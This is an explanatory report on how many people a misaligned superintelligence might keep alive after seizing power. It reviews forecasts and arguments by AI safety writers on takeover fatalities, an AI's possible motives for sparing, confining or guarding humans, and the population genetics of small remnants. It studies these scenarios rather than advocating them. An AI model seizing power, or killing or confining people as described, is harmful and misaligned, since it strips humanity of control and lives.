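# Small human remnants: how few people a superintelligence might keep alive, and whether humanity would survive in them

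## What a human remnant is and how its size is measured

A human remnant is a population of between a few thousand and a few million people who are the only humans left. This report considers a remnant left by an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, in which an AI seizes power, most people die, and the AI keeps some alive. The main questions are how many people the group would contain, how long it could last, and whether humanity would have survived if it did last. The answers come mostly from population genetics, conservation biology, anthropology and ethics. Research on AI mainly helps explain why an AI would keep anyone alive and what resources that would take.

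### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, though definitions differ on how large its lead must be. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses the stronger phrase "vastly more capable than humans". The size of the lead affects the death toll, since an AI with only a modest lead might need to kill many people to win.

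The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines an AI as misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. Such an AI could threaten people without hating them if they, or the land and energy they live on, were in the way of its goals. According to the report, experts disagree widely about whether AI could slip out of human control at all, and some give weight to outcomes as severe as human extinction.

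*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a usable definition of takeover. Misaligned AIs end up seizing effectively all power, and they do so by means other than deals with humans that they then largely honour. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, distinguishes domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation), and treats extinction separately. A remnant would be disenfranchised almost by definition. It would also be dominated, even if its keeper, the AI that controls its living conditions, never interfered, because Bales counts the mere ability to control people as domination. Whether it was incapacitated would depend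 on how the keeper treated it.

### Why some people might live

These definitions don't specify how many people die. The Redwood Research notes conclude that if the AI held all power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, as machines boiled the oceans or stripped the biosphere for energy and materials. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer by the volunteers and specialists of AISafety.info, argues that people in remote places would die too. Many forecasters expect them to survive, by analogy with nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. But the explainer points out that the damage from an exponentially growing industrial base would not be limited to a blast radius. The industrial base could cover the Earth's surface with factories and data centres, or cool the whole environment close to absolute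 zero for efficient computing.

The argument assumes the AI has no reason at all to keep people alive. A very weak reason might be enough to reverse the conclusion, since keeping people alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources. Greenblatt thinks the AI will more likely than not have some such reason. But an AI with a weak reason could still destroy the biosphere and keep humans alive in a shelter. The reason would also do little to protect people during the takeover if killing them helps the AI win. Greenblatt guesses that if an AI takes over, about half of all people die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction (the death of every human being) is about 25%.

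A superintelligence that decided to keep humans might not keep all of them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an essay that disputes the reasons others have offered an AI for preserving humanity, compares humans to three-toed sloths, which could be conserved with a few thousand animals rather than a billion. An AI that valued humans only as an example of a species might reason the same way. The idea dates back to at least 2017, when the physicist Max Tegmark listed twelve possible futures with AI. According to the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), the "Conquerors" get rid of humanity, while the "Zookeeper" keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

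In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies to Greenblatt that a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so either they would stop the AI early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, and only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill around half the passengers.

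This is a decent argument against an accidental 50%, but a much weaker one against a remnant, because a keeper that wants 10,000 people can stop at that number on purpose instead of reaching it by luck. Levin allows for this and puts "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions" in the same category as outright extinction.

### A ladder of sizes

Death tolls given as percentages make important differences in the number of survivors look small. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, far more than a remnant. For only 5,000 to remain, 99.99994% would have to die.

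| People alive | Share of 8 billion | A real comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | The passengers of the *Mayflower*, who numbered 102 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | Slightly more than the Caribbean island of Montserrat |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | Roughly the English city of Birmingham |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | Vietnam |
| 8 billion | Everyone | The whole world in late 2022 |

The bottom rung is too small to be a remnant in the sense used here, and the top two are too large, but they are included for scale. The rung at 5,000 is the threshold used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that counted any smaller population as extinction. A population of 1 million is 200 times as large, and much changes between the two sizes, including the genetic risks and the number of trades and languages that people could keep going.

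### Heterozygosity, drift and founders

A headcount gives the number of people alive today, but it is a much poorer guide to the health of their descendants, which requires some genetics to assess.

A person carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and many genes come in several versions. Heterozygosity is the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population are different versions. It is zero when everybody has the same version. Genetic drift, the random change in how common each version is from one generation to the next, reduces heterozygosity over time. A version that only a few people carry can vanish because those people have no children, or because their children happen to inherit the other copy. Such accidents have little effect in a population of millions but add up quickly in a population of a hundred.

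Newcomers help ordinary small populations keep their genetic diversity. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples 2024), a review of how biologists measure population size, illustrates this with a simulation. A completely isolated population with an effective size (defined below) of 100 settles at a heterozygosity of about 0.17 for the type of genetic marker in the model. If it is connected to nine similar populations and receives one migrant per generation, the figure rises to about 0.56. Even one migrant every ten generations doubles the isolated population's heterozygosity. A remnant that lives as a single group cannot receive newcomers, because by definition there are no other humans.

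Small closed groups also become inbred. After enough generations everyone is related, so a child more often inherits the same version of a gene from one ancestor through both parents. Many harmful versions cause damage only when a person has two copies. The resulting loss of health and fertility is called inbreeding depression.

A bottleneck is a sharp fall in a population's numbers that removes genetic variation, and the founders are the people from whom all later members descend. Here, the takeover is the bottleneck and the founders are the survivors who have descendants, who may be far fewer than all the survivors. A bottleneck still affects long-run genetic drift after numbers recover. Waples gives a made-up series of five generations with 200, 100, 30, 400 and 1,000 adults. The ordinary average is 346, but the harmonic mean, which gives small generations more weight and determines long-run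 drift, is only 96.

### Census size and effective size

Census size, written N, is the number of people actually alive. Effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. In the ideal population every adult has the same chance of being the parent of any given child. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931 and worked out that an ideal population of N breeding individuals loses heterozygosity at a rate of 1/(2N) per generation, as Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, recount. For a real population one puts Ne in place of N. Starting from heterozygosity H₀, what remains after t generations is

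Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

Take a village with 1,000 adults, 500 men and 500 women. (Geneticists usually leave children out of N, and Waples does too, so the village as a whole would be larger.) If each adult of a given sex has the same chance of parenthood, Ne is 1,000. Suppose instead that only 50 of the men father any children. Wright's formula for unequal numbers of fathers and mothers is

Ne = 4 × Nm × Nf / (Nm + Nf)

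where Nm is the number of fathers and Nf the number of mothers. It gives 4 × 50 × 500 / 550, or about 182. The village still has 1,000 adults, and it drifts like a village of 182.

In a milder case, the 50 men father 80% of the children and the other 450 share the rest equally. The equivalent number of fathers is one divided by the sum of the squares of each man's chance of fathering any given child, which is 78 for this village. The formula then gives an Ne of about 269. In the table, the pattern repeats in every generation, and 40 generations are roughly a thousand years.

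| Who fathers the children | Ne | Heterozygosity lost per generation | Lost after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 men, with equal chances | 1,000 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 50 men father 80% of them | 269 | 0.19% | 7% |
| 50 men father all of them | 182 | 0.28% | 10% |
| 10 men father all of them | 39 | 1.3% | 40% |

The time horizon matters as much as the number of fathers. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, counts a takeover as causing extinction only if the last human dies within 300 years, or about twelve generations. Even the village with ten fathers loses only about 14% of its genetic diversity in that time, so a group could easily outlast the 300 years and still be in slow genetic decline.

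Animal breeders do produce populations like the village in the last row. Wright calculated that a horse breed of nearly 700 animals had an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because owners favoured a few stallions. Reproduction is less unequal among humans left to themselves. *Sex-Biased Evolutionary Forces Shape Genomic Patterns of Human Diversity* describes the human mating system as moderately polygynous: more men than women have no children, and more men than women have very many. But *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which uses data on 90 human populations and 49 other mammals, finds that this inequality falls within a fairly narrow range in humans. A village with ten fathers would therefore be unusual, but a keeper who decided who had children might make a remnant that unequal, or unusually equal.

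The sex ratio also matters less than the village example suggests. A split of 70 to 30 among the parents reduces Ne by only 16%, and a split of 9 to 1 reduces it to 0.36 of N. Waples argues that Ne is usually lowered because some parents have many more surviving children than others of the same sex. If the variance in the number of offspring equals the mean, as it does when chance alone determines who the parents are, Ne equals N. If the variance is four times the mean, Ne is 0.4 of N. Ne also differs from the number of people who become parents. In one of the review's invented examples, two of ten adults have all 75 offspring, one having 50 and the other 25, and Ne is 1.8. If six more adults have one offspring each and the second parent has 19 instead of 25, Ne rises only to 2.0.

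Two large surveys of wild species that Waples cites found median ratios of effective to census size of 0.23 and 0.24, with birds at 0.48 and invertebrates at 0.09. At 0.24, a remnant with 5,000 adults would have an effective size of about 1,200. The limited inequality among humans suggests that their ratio could be higher, though a median across such different animals is weak evidence about people. A minimum number for humanity is therefore ambiguous unless it is identified as an effective or census size. Census size still matters because, according to work that Mergeay and colleagues summarise, the number of different gene versions in a population follows it, as distinct from the population's heterozygosity.

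### Groups that support themselves and groups with a keeper

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of persisting for a stated time under stated conditions. A population large enough to have a 50% chance of lasting a century may be too small to have a 99% chance of lasting a millennium. The conditions matter even more, because most published minimums are for populations that have to look after themselves.

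A self-supporting group can die out even if it is genetically healthy. Growing or catching food, treating the sick and defending the group each take a certain number of healthy adults. A bad harvest or an epidemic can leave the group with too few. In a very small group, chance alone can do the same if a run of years brings few births or nearly all boys. An estimate of the size a self-supporting group needs has to include a margin for these risks on top of the number needed for genetic health.

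A keeper could remove much of that margin. People in a supplied shelter do not starve when the harvest fails, and they do not need enough adults to farm, build and stand guard. But the drift formula has no term for food, so supplies do not change a group's rate of genetic loss unless they also change who has surviving children. Waples notes that captivity can raise or lower a population's effective size, depending on how its managers run it. A minimum population size from field biology may therefore be much higher than a kept group needs to avoid demographic collapse, but about right for limiting its genetic loss.

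There are cases in between. An AI with no interest in rapid industrial growth might fence off a region and let its inhabitants farm it, so that they fed themselves but did not have to defend themselves. It might also ignore some survivors, and the usual estimates would then apply to them for as long as the AI's projects left them a habitable place to live. A kept group faces a risk that no field estimate includes, because all its food, air and medicine would come from its keeper, and it would last only as long as the keeper went on providing them.

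## How many people a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to keep

Most writers on AI takeover have asked whether a misaligned superintelligence would keep any humans alive at all, and the optimists among them point out that doing so would take very little of its resources. But if supporting all 8 billion people would take almost nothing, an AI willing to support 5,000 would save very little by stopping there, so its keeping so few would need a separate explanation.

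### What it would cost to keep everyone

The human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a little under a quarter of the electricity the world generates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this calculation in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a Q&A page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the same rate, a remnant of 5,000 needs 0.5 megawatts, which one large wind turbine could supply.

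A person's body burns about 100 watts, so feeding 8 billion people takes at least 8 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a superintelligence that captured all of it could feed everyone on about two quadrillionths of its supply. Energy lost in growing food would add to this, as would heat, light, air and medicine, but even 100 times as much energy per person would total less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

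Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes of September 2025, argues that the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive is delay. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the habitat people depend on, so the AI would have to wait. Meanwhile the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, so an AI that wants as many of them as possible loses a few whenever it waits. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. With a delay of that length, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

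The share of its resources the AI would give up depends on what it saves. Sparing the Earth's environment takes the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boil takes less. Uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers, takes less still, and Greenblatt guesses that it might be nearer a trillionth. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt describes how the shelter option might go. The AI expands at full speed until it can easily build shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then resumes. After that, even giving humans a whole star would take almost nothing compared with what the AI lost by pausing.

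Sparing the Earth would also take ongoing work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave little light for the Earth. The Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but leaving a gap for it would be harder than that suggests. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would have to keep moving, and waste heat from the collectors could overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. They think an AI could probably manage all this with some effort. Keeping people in a shelter would avoid the problem, which is one reason to imagine survivors living indoors.

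### The case that an AI would pay

Two years before Greenblatt, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He was commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Christiano replied that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

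Christiano also argues from humans, the only very smart minds anyone has observed. He thinks they would collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weaker creatures exist. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so it would be strange to feel sure that an AI would be a million times less kind than we are. The human example is decent evidence that slight kindness isn't a fluke, but it is only one example, and not a very comforting one, since people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them.

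Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, conditional on a takeover by misaligned AI. A small motive to keep humans alive is about 85% likely, either because the AI cares a little or because someone else would reward it for keeping them. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, race other AIs, or neglect something so minor. Together these give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. A further 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, slightly improves the odds that humans are kept alive.

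| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industry hasn't already caused extinction. They include deaths from failed attempts as well as from the successful one, and Greenblatt thinks the toll could be anything from almost nobody to most people. The last column adds up to roughly 25%, Greenblatt's overall figure for the chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which accounts for the rest of the expected deaths. "Death" here includes changing people drastically without their consent, but not uploading people who agree to it.

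These estimates imply that small remnants are unlikely. The gap between 25% and 15% in the first row is a 10% chance that industry kills a large share of people and spares the rest. Greenblatt estimates that these cases add about 7 percentage points to expected deaths, so on average they kill around 70% of people and leave about 2.4 billion alive. Small remnants can therefore be only a minority of these cases.

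An older estimate by Greenblatt, in the discussion of Soares's post, comes closer to the question. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. That leaves about a 17% chance of between one person and 80 million surviving. Greenblatt later cut the 50% to 20%, which lowers the 17% to about 7% if the two-thirds still holds. That 7% still includes groups much larger than a remnant.

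The 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little matters most, and nobody has a good way to check it. One reader who accepted the structure of the Redwood Research argument put that chance at 10 to 15%, counting trade with aliens as a source of caring. Using 15% in Greenblatt's arithmetic lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%.

### Why a tiny price might still go unpaid

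Yudkowsky and Soares agree that keeping humans alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources, but they don't think this improves our chances. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take little effort too, and you almost certainly don't do it. Most people also don't put out the small amount of sugar it would take to keep the nearest anthill well fed. On their view, an AI will use 800 gigawatts to support humans only if it prefers that to every other use of the power.

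This is correct, but Greenblatt doesn't claim that an AI would do something just because it takes few resources. The disagreement is over how likely an AI is to want to keep humans alive. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences from its training, including a faint one for free people getting what they want. They expect its other preferences to distort that one. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

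Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of how a faint preference could go wrong without any edits. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that matter is too precious, digitise everyone's brain, and leave the copies in a simulation where the first to master it becomes permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the reality to be stranger. The examples are arguments against the survivors having good lives more than against anyone surviving, and several describe remnants or something close to one.

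Another objection is that a tiny fraction of the universe's resources is still a large amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humanity will probably survive on a very small share of those resources, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. A billionth of that is four galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars. An AI that simply compares options would give these up only if it wanted humanity to survive more than it wanted four galaxies' worth of whatever else it likes. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends all their fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples.

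Greenblatt answers that "caring slightly" can mean two things. An AI might value human survival at a fixed amount, which the vastness of the universe swamps, as with the apples. Or it might be willing to give up a fixed share of what it has, such as a billionth or a trillionth, however much that turns out to be. Greenblatt means the second. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to keep humans. But people aren't like that, and even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. Estimates of what the AI would give up by keeping humans can't settle whether it would be like people in this respect, because that depends on its psychology.

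### Levin's two peaks

Levin, who compared takeovers to airliner crashes, gives other reasons to expect that a takeover would kill either few people or nearly everyone. One is that defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and then the death rate can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Another reason is that the capacity to kill can quickly outgrow the number of people there are to kill. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans had enough bombs to destroy tens of thousands of city centres, and a superintelligence whose abilities kept growing would soon be able to kill far more people than exist.

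For industry to cause a moderate death toll, the AI would also need an odd mix of motives. It would have to care about humans enough to disarm them without killing them, which is probably harder than killing them, yet not mind killing billions as a side effect. Levin doubts that the AI would be so calculating. Levin argues that when current AIs defy people, they are usually confused or acting out a malicious character, and that an AI like that might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

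Levin's overall forecast, published in 2026, has three parts:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny fraction kept in zoo-like conditions.

Levin says this implies about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. That figure follows if one leaves out the 63% and assumes that half of people die in the middle band, so Levin treats nearly every outcome with few deaths as one without a takeover. Greenblatt thinks AIs could seize all power and leave most people alive, and this difference explains much of the gap between 50% and 89%.

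We can't tell from the 29% how likely a remnant is, because Levin doesn't break it down by outcome. The arguments about defences and overkill don't help with that either, because, like the airliner comparison, they have little bearing on an AI that chose how many people to keep.

### Why a keeper might stop at a few thousand

The toy model below comes from none of the authors cited here and is only an illustration. Count all costs in units of one person's upkeep. Keeping N people then costs

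F + N

where F is the fixed cost, the delay that the AI accepts once, however many people it saves. The AI also gets some value V(N) from having N people. It picks the N that makes V(N) − F − N as large as possible, or keeps nobody if every choice leaves it worse off. Suppose F is 20 billion.

If every person is worth the same to the AI, it keeps everyone or no one. If keeping all 8 billion people takes 28 billion units, the AI keeps them all when each is worth 4 units (32 billion in total) and none when each is worth 3 (24 billion). It wouldn't choose to keep 5,000 at any value per person, because each extra person is either worth their upkeep or not.

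Suppose the AI wants humanity to exist but doesn't care how many humans there are. It gets a fixed amount of value if the group is large enough to last, and nothing for anyone beyond that. Assuming a minimum viable population of 5,000 for illustration, the AI keeps exactly 5,000 people if that value is more than about 20 billion, and nobody otherwise.

In between, each extra person might be worth something, but less than the one before. Suppose every tenfold increase is worth the same amount, so going from 1,000 people to 10,000 is as good as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The best number then depends on how much a tenfold increase is worth. The fixed cost, F, sets a floor on that number, because a small gain wouldn't justify a long delay. The floor is about 1 billion people when F is 20 billion, and about 800,000 when F is 10 million.

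| How the AI values people | Number kept if F is 20 billion | Number kept if F is 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts the same | 8 billion or none | 8 billion or none |
| Only a lasting group counts | 5,000 or none | 5,000 or none |
| Each tenfold increase counts the same | At least 1 billion, or none | At least 800,000, or none |

On Greenblatt's figures, the fixed cost is vastly more than the upkeep of 20 billion people, since a whole star is trivial compared with the delay and could feed trillions of times as many people as are now alive. That pushes the last row towards everyone or nobody too, which leaves the middle row as the one that could produce a remnant of thousands. It needs an AI that would give up a great deal so that humanity exists, but wouldn't spend another 100 watts on the 5,001st person. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the AI has something better to do with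 the power that all 8 billion people would use. The same question applies to each person separately, and an AI could easily answer it differently for the first few thousand than for the rest.

In the model, the delay is the same however many people the AI keeps, which can't be quite true, because moving more people takes longer. The world's airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year. At that rate they would need over a year and a half to move everyone once, but under two hours to move a million people and about half a minute to move 5,000. A superintelligence with robots and its own factories would be much faster and could build the shelters near where people live, but the last few billion would still take longer than the first few thousand. If the AI loses enough from each day of delay, it stops before it has moved everyone.

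### Motives and the numbers they imply

Time pressure is therefore one of the more plausible reasons an AI would keep only a small number of people. The pressure could come from impatience, if the AI values the near future much more than the distant future. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since they have less to gain from it and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Competition seems the more serious possibility. AI society as a whole would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but an AI that falls a few days behind its rivals may lose most of its share. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI in a race might still save the few thousand people it could move without slowing down. It might just as easily save no one, and AIs that used no resources on humans would tend to win.

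A superintelligence might also keep few people because a small group is easier to guard. The essay that compared humans to three-toed sloths claims that small, supervised groups would be safer for an AI than billions of people. It suggests housing them in a space habitat, where the AI could cut off the air or add a sedative to it if they caused trouble. Soares raises the related concern that a civilisation that has built one superintelligence could build another, which would threaten the first. But an AI that has already won would need few resources to guard people. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI takeover, pointed out in the same discussion that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with feeding that person. Security best explains keeping a small number if the AI is still weak when it chooses how many to keep, and a weak AI is also the kind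 most likely to kill people to win.

Human conquerors usually had a reason to spare more people than a superintelligence would. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, observed that much of a conquered region's value lies in its people, so killing them all defeats the purpose. An AI with robots has no such reason to spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars arrived, and most remaining horses are kept because people like them. The same percentage fall among humans would leave up to 1.6 billion people, too many to count as a small remnant. But horses were still useful for some farm work and sport, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a better artificial horse would have reduced their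 numbers further.

Interest in the species as such, the motive behind the sloth comparison, fits a remnant best because it would lead to the outcome in the middle row of the table. Shulman points out that people who conserve endangered animals aren't trying to give the animals what they want, since they don't generally feed hungry wild animals or find them mates. A keeper with the same attitude might hold a few thousand people indefinitely and take little interest in whether they were happy. Nobody knows how likely a misaligned AI is to have this attitude. Its training data would include many humans who have it, but also a great many other attitudes.

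An AI might instead keep humans because they are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that humans are almost never the best means to an end. A team of a human and an AI plays chess better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed from each other far more than people do, and run them on less energy. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an AI might keep a small population of human caretakers as a backup in case of catastrophe. A commenter objected that this would be a surprisingly inefficient choice for a superintelligence, which is hard to dispute, since machines stored in a vault don't need food.

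Trade would give a misaligned superintelligence a better reason to keep people alive than their usefulness would. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that it could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity if it thought it might later face observers who cared whether it had. These could be aliens, the aliens' own AIs, or whoever is running the universe, if it is a simulation. Greenblatt guessed that 60% of the hope for survival rests on trade and 40% on the AI's own kindness.

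An AI could store data about humans for study or trade instead of keeping living people. A person's two sets of chromosomes take up about 1.6 gigabytes, so the uncompressed genomes of 5,000 people fit on one large hard drive. Unlike a living population, the stored genomes need no air, can't rebel, and don't have to reproduce. In the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the author describes how a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could avoid keeping even uploads. It would let everybody die and restart humanity at a convenient time from genetic data, with AIs posing as the first generation of adults and internet archives supplying the culture. Whether humanity would have survived in that case is a separate question. Stored data is likely to be enough for study or trade, and could include brain scans if the AI took them before people died.

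Living people have an advantage over an archive in trade only if a buyer insists on them. A buyer might care that human lives continued without a break, or might not trust a restored copy. But a buyer who cares whether people stay alive probably also cares how they live and how many there are. Such a buyer would pay for all 8 billion if the extra cost were small, which is the case in the first row of the table. So trade seems more likely to lead to an archive or to billions of survivors than to a few thousand.

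An AI might also leave survivors without choosing how many. A takeover that relied on an engineered pandemic and killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI in no hurry might not bother to hunt them down. Soares doubts that it would leave clever enemies behind, though survivors without chip factories or a power grid would be a long way from building a rival AI. The AI's industry would still reach them eventually unless the AI had some reason to stop it. Until then, they would be worse off than the total suggests because they would be scattered, perhaps in thousands of bands of a few dozen or a few hundred people, many with no way to reach the next one.

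## How small a population can be before its genes fail

A few dozen survivors, whether in an isolated band or a shelter, would still have most of humanity's genetic variation. But if the group never grew, its descendants would lose most of that variation within a few thousand years.

A small closed population suffers three kinds of genetic harm. Its members become related, so more children inherit the same harmful mutation from both parents. It loses variation that it might need to adapt to new conditions. And mildly harmful mutations spread by chance until everyone has them, which can end in what geneticists call mutational meltdown. At an effective size of 100, the average child is as inbred as a child of first cousins after about 300 years, half the variation is gone after about 3,500 years, and meltdown takes roughly 10,000 to 25,000 years.

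### Inbreeding depression

Most people carry a few mutations that have no noticeable effect in a person with one copy but cause disease in a person with two. The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in an ancestor the parents share. It is 1/16 for children of first cousins.

In a small closed population F rises even if nobody marries a cousin. If people pair up at random, F is simply the share of the original heterozygosity that the population has lost:

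F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

With an effective population size of 50, the inbreeding coefficient F rises by about 1 percentage point per generation. It passes 1/16 after six or seven generations, or about 160 years.

It is hard to measure how much inbreeding harms people, because families in which cousins marry often also differ from their neighbours in wealth and education. Gao, Waggoner and colleagues (2015), in *An Estimate of the Average Number of Recessive Lethal Mutations*, avoided this problem by studying the Hutterites, a religious group who live on communal farms in North America and own their property in common. Hutterites also keep thorough family trees, and doctors have closely recorded their genetic diseases since the 1950s. According to *Development of a diagnostic DNA chip*, which describes a test for 30 inherited disorders in the group, 1,265 Hutterites emigrated to the United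 States in 1874 and 443 of them settled in three colonies. There are now about 45,000 Hutterites.

Gao and colleagues traced 1,642 living members of one Hutterite branch back through 13 generations to 64 founders. For each founder, they ran 5,000 simulations in which that founder carried a mutation that kills or sterilises anyone with two copies, and followed its inheritance down the family tree. In 57% of the simulations, the mutation had disappeared by 1950. In 8.1%, at least one person born after 1950 had two copies.

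Doctors had found three diseases of this kind in the real family tree, one of them cystic fibrosis. If three is 8.1% of the total, the founders carried about 37 such mutations in total, or 0.58 each. This estimate is rough because it rests on three diseases, and the plausible range is 0.2 to 1.7 per person. It also leaves out mutations that kill embryos, because nobody would have recorded those deaths. In mice, 40–50% of the mutations researchers have made to disable a gene kill an animal before birth if it has two copies. If the proportion is similar for human mutations, each person carries one or two recessive lethal mutations.

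For children of first cousins, this implies an extra risk of about 1.8 percentage points of a lethal recessive disease that appears after birth. Surveys that Gao and colleagues cite found 3.5–4.4 points more deaths before reproductive age than in the general population. A higher figure is expected because the surveys also include deaths from milder mutations and probably some effects of poverty. *The Genomic Load of Deleterious Mutations* (Morris 2015) notes that more than 90% of children of first cousins have no recessive disease and are as healthy as the rest of the population.

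The same data allow a rough estimate of how many children a remnant would lose to inbreeding. Geneticists count harmful mutations in "lethal equivalents", where two mutations that each kill half the people with two copies count as one. Earlier studies put the human total at 0.56–0.7 for each of a person's two sets of genes. Taking the higher figure, the share of children who die because of inbreeding is about 1 − e^(−0.7F), where F is the inbreeding coefficient. At an effective size of 50, that is around 8% after 300 years and 21% after 1,000 years. These deaths would be terrible to live with, but they wouldn't end a population whose women had four or five children each.

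These estimates leave out reduced fertility, which would make things worse, and purging, which would make things better. Purging happens when children with two copies of a harmful mutation die, which makes the mutation rarer. Gao and colleagues saw signs of it in a second simulation, on a larger family tree, where 69% of the lethal mutations disappeared, compared with 60% of harmless ones. Most of the loss was therefore due to chance, since drift removes harmful and harmless mutations alike.

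Drift also made some of the surviving mutations common. About 7% of people in the branch carry a cystic fibrosis mutation that is rare in other Europeans, and a similar share carry a mutation that causes intellectual disability and has turned up only in Hutterites. A group with few founders tends to have fewer kinds of inherited disease than a large population but far higher rates of the ones it has, which makes them easier to test for.

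### Loss of variation

The formula for heterozygosity, Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ, shows how much population size matters over long periods. The table uses 25-year generations, so 1,000 years is 40 generations and 10,000 years is 400.

| Effective size | Heterozygosity left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years | Time until the average child is as inbred as a child of first cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
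| 50 | 67% | 2% | 160 years |
| 500 | 96% | 67% | 1,600 years |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 16,000 years |

A population ten times as large takes ten times as long to lose the same share of its genetic variation. The formula leaves out new mutations, which add a little variation back. Including them would make almost no difference to the first row but would matter more to the last one over much longer periods.

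A small group of founders can keep most of the genetic diversity of the population they came from if their numbers grow quickly. A group of k unrelated founders has 1 − 1/(2k) of that population's heterozygosity, so 25 founders have 98%. If their numbers then double every generation, they will have lost only about 4% in total by the time there are a few thousand of them. If they stay at an effective size of 25 for 1,000 years, they lose 55%.

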